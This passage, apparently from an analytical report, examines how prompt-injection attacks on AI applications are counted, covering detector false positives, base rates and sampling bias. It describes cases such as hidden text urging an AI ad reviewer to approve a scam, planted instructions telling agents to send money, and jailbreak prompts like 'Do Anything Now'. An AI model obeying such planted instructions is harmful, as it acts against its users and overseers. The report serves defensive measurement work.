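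The most serious case is a scam advertisement for "military glasses". The page contains 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement, using invisible text, several languages and various encodings. This is much better evidence of criminal intent than a planted joke, because the seller would profit if the reviewer approved it. But Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed ad checker.

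Unit 42 ranks severity by what the author asked for, because it has little information about which techniques succeed. An instruction to delete a database is therefore "critical" even if no AI system with access to a database ever loads the page. Two of its results also appear to conflict with those of Khodayari and colleagues, but differences in definition may explain much of the gap:

- Unit 42 classifies 85.2% of the methods for getting past safeguards as social engineering, while Khodayari and colleagues classify 99% of instructions as overrides. Both studies include the same sentence about printing "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 calls it social engineering.
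- Unit 42 found 37.8% of instructions in visible text, while Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% were not visible. Their definition of hidden text includes text outside the visible part of the window and text with low contrast, some of which a person could read by scrolling or looking closely. Unit 42 counts text in a page's footer as visible.

The two companies' lists also overlap, so their reports are not fully independent evidence. Both include a website with instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal.

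A planted instruction is more dangerous if its author can bring agents to it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. One used fake software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first raised their pages in search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. Two campaigns add very little to a count of pages, but they could account for a much larger share of the planted instructions that agents read.

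### Email, social media and agent add-ons

Researchers can't scan private email as they scan the web, and experiments are a poor substitute for a count. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test of one email summariser without a guardrail. Gibney hid an instruction in an email and set the criteria for success in advance. The test shows that such a system can follow hidden instructions, but not how often people send emails that contain them.

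Estimates for social media depend heavily on what researchers search for. Zhang and colleagues counted several types of attack on Moltbook. Another study of the same network, cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), found "action-inducing language" in 18.4% of posts. That rate is more than 20,000 times the rate of affected pages in Common Crawl, but the category could include a harmless recommendation to try a new tool.

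Agents can also load skills, which are add-on packages of written instructions and sometimes code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a survey of 142,836 published skills, of which 17,822 (12.5%) referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. Those skills had 6.7 million installations. These figures measure exposure. Fetching instructions from someone else's page gives an attacker an opportunity, but the page may contain nothing harmful.

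Confirmed malicious skills are harder to study because they disappear. For *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026), researchers tried to collect the malicious skills listed in an earlier benchmark, which gave only names and links, but could retrieve just 56. After running and reading those skills, they removed 12 (21%) as possibly mislabelled. A published list of threats can therefore become impossible to check within months, and some entries may be wrong.

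Some GitHub projects use hidden text to coordinate their own AI agents. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) studies hidden text for AI systems in issues, comments and other project pages, and separates these cases from attacks. A search that counted all hidden instructions as attacks would wrongly include this legitimate use.

### From planted to obeyed

Of the web studies, only one has figures for any stage after planting, and those come from a laboratory.

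| Source | Planted | Read by a deployed AI system | Obeyed | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Counts and prevalence | Not measured | Tested in a laboratory | Not measured |
| Google | Categories and a relative rise | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 | Shares and 12 cases | Not measured | Not measured | Rated by intent only |
| Sewani | Ten cases | Not measured | Not measured | Rated by intent only |

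The prevalence and compliance figures from Khodayari and colleagues together give a rough sense of scale. An agent that loaded random pages and obeyed 1.6% of the instructions on them would obey about one for every 8 million pages, or one for every 1.6 million if it obeyed 8%. At those rates, a service that loaded a billion pages a day would obey roughly 125 to 650 instructions a day, most of them requests for nonsense. The calculation assumes that pages are chosen at random and that agents behave like the models in the test, and neither is likely to be true.

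Some website owners may already have better data. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 instructions on 18 hosts that act as traps for AI systems. One is to request a particular page and include the model's name and the sum of 9,728 and 57,948 in the request. An ordinary crawler would not do the addition, so a request containing 67,676 is strong evidence that an AI system read the instruction and obeyed it. An owner who also knew how many times AI systems had loaded the page containing the instruction could divide the number of correct answers by that total to get a compliance rate for deployed systems.

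## How far do detection errors distort the count?

Guardrails score text by how closely it resembles an attack, which is less reliable than the arithmetic traps that some website owners set for AI systems. Where real attacks are rare, even a low rate of false positives can mean that most flagged events are harmless.

### Why rare attacks make most flags false

Analysts describe a detector's errors with these measures:

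- Recall = flagged attacks ÷ all attacks
- False-positive rate = flagged harmless requests ÷ all harmless requests
- Precision = flagged attacks ÷ all flagged events

The share of requests that a detector flags depends on its recall, its false-positive rate and the prevalence, which is the true share of requests that are attacks:

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

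The first product represents the attacks the detector catches, and the second represents the harmless requests it flags by mistake. In the invented example below, a guardrail with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate screens 10 million requests, of which 0.1% are attacks.

| | Attacks | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 99,900 | 108,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 9,890,100 | 9,891,100 |
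| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 108,900 flags, 9,000 are real attacks, a precision of 8.3%. A company that reported the flagged share (1.09%) as its attack rate would report about eleven times the true rate, even though its detector missed 1,000 attacks.

A 1% false-positive rate means that 1% of harmless requests are flagged, not that 99% of flags are correct. With 999 harmless requests for every attack, the rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the flags to be real attacks, and to 0.01%, or one mistake in 10,000 harmless requests, for 90% of them to be real.

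*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of interpreting an alarm without considering how rare the event is. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit how well such software can perform.

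Missed attacks affect the total much less than false positives do. If recall in the example fell from 90% to 45%, the guardrail would flag 4,500 fewer requests, a drop of 4%. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with false positives at Pinterest, where they estimate how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

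Precision also changes with the share of requests that are attacks. If half of all requests were attacks, as might happen in a game like Lakera's Gandalf, the guardrail in the example would have a precision of 99%. The same guardrail could be wrong about most of its flags in a shop. A vendor that checked its flags mainly on game traffic would therefore greatly overestimate the accuracy of its production figures.

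### Correcting the total

If an analyst knows the detector's error rates, the formula can be turned around to estimate prevalence. Call the flagged share *s*, the prevalence *v*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*:

*s* = *vr* + (1 − *v*)*f*

*s* − *f* = *v*(*r* − *f*)

*v* = (*s* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade text. In the example, the estimator gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which is 0.1%, the correct answer.

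However, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate ruins the estimate:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---:|---:|
| 0.8% | 0.32% |
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% (correct) | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

Measuring the false-positive rate on 10,000 harmless requests would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, which is wide enough to cover every row in the table. Reducing the standard error of the prevalence estimate to a tenth of the true value would take about 1.25 million harmless requests, and the analyst would have to be sure that they were harmless.

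*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a classifier to find mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, had the same problem. At a prevalence near one in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless the classifier produces almost no false positives. The researchers avoided this by applying the correction only to reports that an earlier search had picked out, 78% of which were real cases. A guardrail vendor could similarly correct the count within a group of highly suspicious requests, but that count would omit any attacks outside the group.

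The corrected estimate is negative whenever the flagged share falls below the false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a language model to judge whether pairs of review comments are similar, sets such estimates to zero. If a vendor did this every month, its average would be too high, because negative months would be raised to 0% while high months stayed unchanged. Readers could also mistake a reported 0% for evidence that there were no attacks, when it shows only that false positives can account for every flag.

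The correction is also unstable when recall is close to the false-positive rate, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With a recall of 12% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the analyst divides by the difference, 0.02, which multiplies any error in the flagged share by 50. A detector that flags nothing gives the analyst no count to correct. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that checked a deployed agent's conversations for failures caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns and flagged no conversations in one batch. The study concerns failures rather than attacks, but a guardrail that flagged nothing would be just as uninformative.

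### What tests of real detectors have found

The correction assumes that a detector's error rates are the same in production as in the test used to measure them. Recent evaluations give little reason to expect this.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on the text that an agent's tools return. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attack present, so any flag was a false positive. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, gave the message "Password updated." the maximum score of 1.00.

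The figures below show how much the rate can depend on the text. They are all for the same version of a free ProtectAI detector at its default threshold.

| Harmless text | False-positive rate | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Educational web pages | 0.5% | Liu |
| Business emails | 1.2% | Liu |
| Documentation of software projects | 9.8% | Liu |
| Prompts about security and similar topics | 21.6% | Shire and Kim |
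| Tool outputs in AgentDojo | 30.1% | Liu |
| Tool outputs in τ-bench | 66.9% | Liu |

The fourth row comes from *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), which deliberately uses prompts that are likely to cause false alarms. Any of these figures could be accurate for some application, but none is a safe estimate of the detector's general false-positive rate.

Some newer detectors did far better. Horizon-Labs' model flagged none of the 339 harmless outputs from AgentDojo and 0.7% of those from τ-bench, and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 models flagged at most 0.6% of either. But a test of this size can't show that a detector's false-positive rate is low enough to count rare attacks accurately. A detector that wrongly flags 0.9% of harmless outputs has about a 5% chance of flagging none of 339. If attacks made up 0.1% of traffic and that detector caught 90% of them, about nine in ten of its flags would still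 be false.

Recall varies just as much. With each detector's threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless text, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in the BIPIA benchmark but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though not on the attacks Liu used for the test. Liu concludes that detectors work best on inputs whose form resembles their training data. Liu did not test closed commercial services, so Lakera Guard and its competitors could have quite different error rates.

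Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found similar variation when they trained several detectors on three public datasets and tested them in four settings. The table shows the recall of one detector, based on the language model DeBERTa, at different false-positive rates. The last column is for LLM Guard, a security toolkit whose injection scanner uses the ProtectAI detector described above.

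| Test prompts | DeBERTa, 1% false positives | DeBERTa, 5% | DeBERTa, 10% | LLM Guard, 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unseen prompts from the training datasets | 74% | 94% | 97% | 27% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 34% | 52% | 59% | 21% |
| Injections and harmless prompts that resemble them | 35% | 60% | 64% | 0.3% |
| Larger, standard injection benchmark | 10% | 29% | 45% | 33% |

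At a false-positive rate of 1%, LLM Guard caught none of the injections in the third setting, but it did better than the DeBERTa detector on the standard benchmark, so neither detector is better in every setting. The figures are rough. The first row uses only 40 harmless prompts, too few to measure a 1% rate, and in the third row the DeBERTa detector's recall at a 5% false-positive rate had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across three training runs.

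These differences would make a Rogan–Gladen correction unreliable even if the analyst knew the false-positive rate exactly. For example, an analyst might use the 74% recall from the first row when the traffic actually resembles the last row, where recall is 10%. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a true prevalence of 0.1%, the estimate would be 0.012%, about an eighth of the true figure.

### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

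Many false alarms come from particular words, such as "ignore" in a customer's harmless request. Researchers test for this with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three of these trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the Granite guard model wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one trigger word (two prompts) and 10.62% of those with three (twelve prompts). Two other guard models flagged none, so this weakness is avoidable. However, a low score alone doesn't show that a detector works, because one that never flagged anything would also score zero.

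*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) added a single trigger word to harmless input. Refusal rates rose by 40–50%, both in models trained to resist attacks and in separate guard systems. Adding other words had no such effect, which is good evidence that the trigger word itself causes the refusals. In a realistic example from *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a model trained to resist injection refused documentation explaining how to "ignore whitespace differences", though that test used only 61 harmless samples.

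Shire and Kim trained a detector that scored 0.988 out of 1 on held-out prompts, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. But attacks made up 53% of those prompts, so the score doesn't show how the detector would perform when attacks are rare. It wrongly flagged 1.24% of the ordinary harmless prompts. At that rate, if attacks were 0.1% of traffic, only about 7.5% of flagged prompts would be attacks, even if the detector caught every attack.

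The same detector flagged 31% of the harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related subjects that Shire and Kim had selected from public collections of conversations and instructions. An application's apparent attack rate could therefore depend partly on how often its users discuss security. If such prompts made up 5% of a programming assistant's traffic and 0.1% of a shop's, the detector would flag 2.7% of the assistant's requests and 1.3% of the shop's, even with no attacks on either.

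Counting only high-confidence detections would not solve the problem of false positives. In one training run, the detector scored about 32% of the difficult harmless prompts in Shire and Kim's full set at 0.9 or higher. Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data reduced false positives on prompts the researchers had written themselves, but much less on prompts from public collections. A vendor that tests only on its own examples could easily conclude, wrongly, that it has fixed the problem.

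### How errors change rankings and trends

Unequal recall may help explain why extraction leads Lakera's ranking, and it can also distort the split between direct and indirect attacks. If an application receives 5,000 direct and 5,000 indirect attacks, and the detector catches 95% of the direct ones and 30% of the indirect ones, it will flag 4,750 direct and 1,500 indirect attacks. In a report based on those flags, 76% of attacks would be direct and 24% indirect, even though the true split was even.

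Two detectors can rank types of attack in opposite order from the same traffic. Among the systems Liu tested on BIPIA, Sheltron caught 87% of injections that changed how a model answered the user's question, but only 16% of a class of attacks on coding tasks. A general-purpose language model, which Liu had told to look for actions the user did not request, caught 1% of the first kind and 61% of the second. If the traffic contained 1,000 attacks of each kind, the first kind would make up 84% of the attacks in Sheltron's log, while the second would make up 98% of those in the language model's log.

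False alarms are also labeled by category. The example at the start of this section has 9,000 real detections and 99,900 false ones. If 20% of the real detections and 64% of the false ones were labeled "system-prompt extraction", that category would make up 60% of all detections. It would be the most common category in the report, but most of it would be harmless text that resembles extraction, such as questions about how the assistant works.

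Detection errors can also create false trends and hide real ones. If the vendor releases an update that raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5%, flagged events rise by 46%, from 108,900 to 158,850, with no change in attacks. If the detector stays the same and the number of attacks doubles, flagged events rise by only 8%.

Even retraining a detector on identical data can shift the count. Shire and Kim trained one model five times, changing only the random starting conditions. Its false-positive rate on ordinary prompts had a standard deviation of 0.47 percentage points across the five runs. On 10 million requests, a difference that size is about 47,000 flagged events, nearly five times the number of attacks in the example.

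A change in the mix of text being screened can create a trend in the flagged share even if the detector stays the same. ProtectAI's detector flagged 1.2% of harmless emails and 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. If it screened only harmless emails and tool outputs, and tool outputs grew from 10% to 30% of the text, the flagged share would rise from 4.1% to 9.9%. Vendors whose customers are replacing chatbots with agents could realistically see this kind of shift.

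Vendors can check whether a detector update created an artificial trend by running the old and new versions on the same traffic. If the new version flags 40% more requests from the same week, the update alone could explain a 40% rise in the count. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest treat unexpected rises as suspect for this reason. Before accepting a rise as real, they rerun the labelling model on the same sample and send the most influential detections to specialists. Guardrail vendors can run these checks only while they still have the prompts.

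### Reviewing flagged events

The simplest remedy is to have people read a random sample of flagged events. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 108,900 in the example, they would expect to find about 83 attacks. That would put precision at 8.3%, give or take about 1.7 percentage points, or roughly 7,100 to 10,900 attacks among the flagged events. This estimate is much more useful than the corrected figure from the Rogan–Gladen formula, and it doesn't require assuming a false-positive rate.

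The review depends on how the reviewers judge intent. A company could use a language model to label more events, but it would have to check that model too. Dobi and colleagues compare their model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers, and note that even this vote differs measurably from a single reviewer's decision.

To estimate missed attacks, reviewers also have to read requests that the detector passed. In the example, the detector passed 9,891,100 requests, of which 1,000 were attacks, or about one in 9,900. A reviewer who read 3,000 of the passed requests would have a 74% chance of finding no attacks.

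If an audit of 3,000 unflagged requests found no attacks, the detector could still have missed more attacks than it caught. If a share *q* of the unflagged requests are attacks, the chance of finding none in *n* is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper limit on *q*, which is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 requests, the limit is 0.1%, or about 9,900 missed attacks, compared with the 9,000 the detector caught. The audit is therefore consistent with any recall from about 48% to 100%.

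Companies can improve on this by sampling suspicious requests more heavily. Dobi and colleagues give items with higher risk scores a greater chance of selection, then reduce their weight to compensate, so an item ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much in the estimate. This increased the share of rule-breaking items in Pinterest's samples 6- to 11-fold.

The method works only if the risk score gives some indication of which requests are attacks. Reviewers will probably never see an attack with a very low score. If they do, it may stand for thousands of others, and the estimate will jump. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, favouring high scores too strongly made the confidence interval nearly three times as wide as it was under a moderate setting.

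### Seeding known attacks

Another way to measure recall is to send test attacks through the live application and see how many the detector flags. If it flags 180 of 200, the estimated recall is 90%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. This requires far less reading than searching for rare missed attacks, and the tester knows the correct label for every request.

But the result applies only to the kinds of attack in the test. PIGuard would look excellent in a test that used BIPIA's attacks but almost useless in one that used AgentDojo's. Real attackers may also change their wording until the detector stops flagging it, which a fixed test set can't reproduce. A company can at least keep the results for each type of attack separate and add new attacks from its own incidents to the test.

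Seeded attacks don't measure false positives. For an agent, a company could adapt Liu's method by running its own tools in a clean test environment and counting how many harmless outputs the detector flags. This would be more informative than a public benchmark because the outputs would have the same format as production outputs. The test would not cover unusual messages from users.

### Comparing two detectors

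Capture–recapture, a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations, can give an estimate of missed attacks without a search through unflagged traffic. Suppose that detector A finds 900 confirmed attacks, detector B finds 600, and 450 appear on both lists. Detector B found 450 of A's 900, or half. If it also finds half of all attacks, its 600 must be half of the total, so the total is 1,200:

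900 × 600 / 450 = 1,200

Together, the detectors found 1,050 different attacks (900 + 600 − 450), so the estimate implies that both missed 150.

The calculation assumes that B is equally likely to catch an attack whether or not A catches it. If both detectors miss the same attacks, the estimate will be too low. For example, if another 1,800 attacks were hidden in images that neither detector can process, the two lists would not change, and the estimate would still be 1,200 rather than 3,000.

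This kind of overlap is likely when detectors share training data or a design. In an extreme case, Liu found that InjecGuard and PIGuard gave identical scores to every input tested. If an analyst compared those two at the same threshold, their lists of attacks would be identical, and the estimated number of missed attacks would be zero.

Detectors with opposite strengths cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If Sheltron and the general-purpose language model faced the same 1,000 attacks of each kind, Sheltron would catch 1,030 and the language model 620. If their successes were independent within each kind, both would catch only about 106 of the same attacks, and the estimate would be about 6,000, three times the true total of 2,000. Estimating each kind separately would avoid this error, but only if the analyst knew which kinds to separate.

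False alarms also inflate the estimate. If each list in the first example also contained 100 harmless requests that the other detector had not flagged, the estimate would rise from 1,200 to 1,556. Reviewers therefore have to confirm which flagged events are attacks before anyone compares the lists.

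## Whose traffic is in the sample, and whose is missing?

A vendor screens only its customers' traffic, and companies don't become customers at random. So even if its detector flagged every attack and nothing else, its count would be correct for the requests it screened but could still be badly wrong for LLM applications in general.

### How an application gets into the sample

A vendor's report includes attacks on an application only if an organisation deploys the application, buys the vendor's product, turns on logging and lets the vendor use the logs for research. If 5% of 100,000 deployed applications use the product, 80% of those keep logs, and the vendor may use the logs from half of those, the report covers 2,000 applications, or 2% of the total. That sample would be large enough if it were random, but each step may remove applications with unusually high or low attack rates.

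Sampling only organisations that have deployed an LLM application biases claims about organisations in general, but not claims about LLM applications. An organisation without an LLM application can't suffer an attack on one, so such a sample will overstate the share of all organisations attacked in this way.

It is harder to assess how companies that buy a security product differ from those that don't. Palo Alto Networks' *GenAI's Impact* (2025) describes trends among more than 7,000 of the company's customers. Such buyers may face more attacks than other companies, because companies with more to lose, such as banks, have more reason to buy, and because some companies buy only after an attack. If attacks come in waves, a company that buys during one will have a high attack rate at first and a lower one later, whether or not the product deters attackers.

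Buyers may also be more careful than other companies. *Am I Infected?* (2025), a study of a service that scans people's internet-connected devices for security problems, notes that its respondents were probably already proactive about security. Careful developers might require a login or limit the number of requests, which would put off casual attackers. The effects that raise the measured rate of attempts are probably stronger than those that lower it, since a developer can do more to stop attacks from working than to stop people from trying, but I know of no vendor figure that settles this.

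Logging could bias the measured attack rate in either direction, depending on whether the product stores prompts by default. Check Point stores prompts unless a customer objects, and the customers most likely to object are banks, hospitals and others with sensitive data. If attackers prefer those targets, the measured rate will be too low. Cloudflare stores no prompts unless a customer asks, and some customers may ask only while they are investigating a problem, which would make the rate too high.

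The effect of requiring customers' permission for research on the measured attack rate is unknown. Large companies may be under-represented because their lawyers can strike clauses allowing research use from a contract. These companies probably attract more attacks than small ones, but they also have far more harmless traffic, so their attack rate per request could be higher or lower.

A vendor can't tell from its own data how far its attack rate is from the rate across all LLM applications. Suppose its customers handle 5% of all LLM application traffic and 0.3% of their requests are attacks. Its logs would be the same whether the attack rate in the other 95% of traffic was 0.05% or 0.6%, but the overall rate would be about 0.06% in the first case (0.05 × 0.3% + 0.95 × 0.05%) and about 0.59% in the second.

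Random sampling only helps a vendor choose among the applications it can already reach. Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino (2026), in *You Get What You Sample*, compared ways of choosing websites for security studies, using 500,000 popular domains and 24.8 million hosts from Common Crawl. Many studies use only the most popular sites, while some combine a fixed block of top sites with a random sample. They found that including the fixed block consistently made estimates less accurate. A vendor that always includes its largest customers could make its own estimates less accurate in the same way.

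### Testers, scanners and demonstrations

Some attacks in a vendor's logs come from people the customer has paid or invited. Companies hire testers to attack their applications, run automated scanners that send thousands of known attack prompts, and offer bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws. The vendor's own staff also send attacks when they demonstrate the product.

Tests can outnumber real attacks. If a shop receives 50 real attacks a month and runs a 5,000-prompt scan once a quarter, 97% of the attacks it receives that quarter are tests (5,000 out of 5,150). Tests can also make attacks appear to be rising. If every new customer tries out the guardrail with 5,000 prompts, a vendor that signs up 200 customers will record a million extra attacks.

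Analysts can look for signs of each kind of test, but all of the signs lead to errors.

| Source | Sign | Tests it misses | Real attacks it may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired testers | Addresses and dates agreed in advance | Unannounced exercises, or testers on a home connection | Attacks from the same network during the test |
| Automated scanners | Known prompts, regular timing, the tool's name in the request | Tools that reword each prompt | Criminals who use the same tools |
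| Bug-bounty hunters | Registered accounts or a later report | Hunters who find nothing and never report | Criminals who also claim rewards |
| Vendor demonstrations | The vendor's own accounts | Demonstrations run from a customer's account | Few, unless someone steals an account |

The errors in the last column are realistic. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one group of attackers who told Gemini, Google's model, to act as a senior security auditor. Google's example of such a prompt describes a search for flaws in a router as an audit. Another group, with suspected links to China, used Strix, a framework for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), against a Japanese technology firm. A third sent thousands of repetitive prompts about known software flaws, which an analyst could easily mistake for a routine scan. None of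 these cases was an attack on an LLM application, but they show that attackers also use professional language and tools, so neither is enough to identify a hired tester.

Bug-bounty records can mislead too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the hacked companies. If that is true, an analyst who removed everyone with a bounty payment from the sample would have removed the extortionist as well.

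Pillar's 2024 figures show why vendors should explain how they handled tests. Sarig describes the data as coming from production applications, and ends by promoting a product that includes "continuous red teaming" (regular simulated attacks). Sarig doesn't say whether Pillar removed those simulated attacks from its data, so the report may count some of Pillar's own tests as real attacks.

Vendors could deal with the uncertainty by publishing two totals, one that excludes only confirmed tests and one that also excludes everything that resembles a test. If the two are close, the uncertainty matters little. If the total falls from 10,000 to 1,000, most of the count depends on a judgement about who was testing. Pooled game data, such as Lakera's, would need a separate line.

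### A million events are not a million observations

Suppose a report covers a million attacks, 500 from each of 2,000 applications, and 60% are extraction attempts. If the attacks were independent, the 95% margin of error would be only 0.1 percentage points. But attacks on the same application tend to be similar, because they exploit the same features and may come from the same people or scripts. The 500th attack on one application therefore adds less information than the first attack on another.

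Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of events per application, and *ρ* (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike two events are when they come from the same application. A *ρ* of 0 means that events from one application are no more alike than events from different ones, while a *ρ* of 1 means that all events from an application are the same on the measured property, so 500 of them provide no more information than one.

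With *ρ* = 0.05:

design effect = 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95

effective observations = 1,000,000 / 25.95 ≈ 38,500

The margin of error grows from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. The *ρ* of 0.05 is assumed, but it isn't extreme. In this example, it means the extraction share varies between applications with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 30 points, *ρ* would be 0.375, and the million events would give only as much precision as about 5,300 independent ones.

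Collecting more events from the same applications hardly helps. With 5,000 events from each, the vendor would have ten million events but only about 39,800 effective observations. It would have about 77,000 if it instead doubled the number of applications, with 500 events from each.

The formula above also assumes that every application contributes the same number of events. If 20 of the 2,000 applications produced half of the million events, *m* would have to be an average weighted by events, about 12,600. The effective number of observations would fall to roughly 1,600, and the margin of error would rise to 2.4 points.

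Events cluster by user as well as by application. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, gathered by offering people free access. The most common jailbreak in the collection, a prompt called "Narotica", appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, an average of about 18 times each. "Do Anything Now" appeared 2,337 times but came from 531 users. Many of the jailbreaks were exact copies of prompts circulating online, so even different users were not making independent choices.

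Removing the busiest addresses is the obvious remedy, but it can also remove persistent attackers. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied a later and larger version of WildChat and removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks. These were fewer than 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. The rule excluded any address with more than 161 conversations, so in a study of attacks it would also exclude a single attacker who exceeded that number from one address.

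The design effect concerns precision, which is how much a figure would vary if the vendor drew another sample in the same way. It doesn't correct for selection. Suppose the true attack rate is 0.3% among a vendor's customers and 0.1% among all applications. With 10,000 independent requests, the vendor would estimate 0.3%, give or take 0.1 points. With 100 million, the margin would shrink to 0.001 points. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate for the vendor's customers, but that estimate is still three times the rate for all applications.

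### What model providers publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google receive traffic from many developers who have never bought a guardrail, so they could fill in much of what guardrail vendors miss. But their threat reports mainly describe selected cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers seven. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 report that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse".

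Selected cases are good evidence that something happens but poor evidence of how often. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were using malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs, and one confirmed case is enough to establish that. OpenAI's June 2025 report lists how many of its ten cases probably originated in China. That number depends on which operations OpenAI found, investigated and chose to publish, so it can't be used to estimate China's share of all misuse.

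How providers find cases also affects which kinds end up in the sample. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company learns of misuse through its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. If partners mostly pass on tips about spies, spies will be over-represented among the cases.

Even a large provider may see only part of an operation. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that attackers increasingly use several models. In a case from the February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI's records did not include the work done elsewhere.

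Most of these cases are also crimes committed with a model rather than attacks on LLM applications. Anthropic does list prompt injection of LiteLLM and OpenClaw among the methods of opportunistic hackers, but gives no count. These are tools for connecting to models and running agents. Google (2026) reported in February that it had not observed advanced persistent threat groups, which are usually state-backed, directly attacking generative AI products. It had observed frequent model extraction, in which companies try to copy a model's abilities. This is different from system-prompt extraction.

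In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. But the researchers selected these 832 from a larger group of banned accounts because there was enough detail to classify each account's techniques.

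That selection rule alone could raise the share of higher-risk accounts in the sample. Suppose each half-year had 100 higher-risk accounts and 200 lower-risk ones, a higher-risk share of 33%. If faster automatic bans in the second half left too little detail to include 120 of the lower-risk accounts, the higher-risk share of the sample would rise to 100 out of 180, or 56%.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but also point to more requests for help inside networks that attackers had already entered. Those requests come from the same selected accounts, so they are not independent evidence. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, which is stronger evidence of a real change because that number would probably have risen if the researchers had started selecting accounts with longer records.

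### Chat collections that anyone can inspect

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are public, so any researcher can download the conversations and recount them. But both cover people who volunteered to use free chat services. Zhao and colleagues, who built WildChat, offered ChatGPT without an account to anyone who agreed twice to the release of their conversations. They warn that anonymity may have attracted people with more toxic requests, and that links to the service on Reddit may have brought in a disproportionate number of users from some communities.

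*Trust No Bot* (2024) also suggests that the arrangement may encourage people to bring sensitive or forbidden tasks to WildChat. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that WildChat's users may have low incomes or live in countries that ban ChatGPT. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with a random sample of Microsoft Bing Copilot users and found that its mix of tasks most resembled that of the heaviest Copilot users. They also found that spikes in WildChat's later traffic came from many prompts built on identical templates, as a script would send.

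LMSYS-Chat-1M has a different bias. Its conversations come from a demonstration of one model and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes them as evaluation sessions and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts come disproportionately early in a conversation. The share of messages that are attacks therefore depends on conversation length. If 4% of conversations open with an attack and contain no others, attacks make up 2% of messages when each conversation has two messages, but 0.4% when each has ten.

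Zhao and colleagues ran one OpenAI classifier for harmful content over several collections. Because the detector stayed the same, their results give a rare view of how much recruitment can matter.

| Collection | How conversations entered it | User messages flagged |
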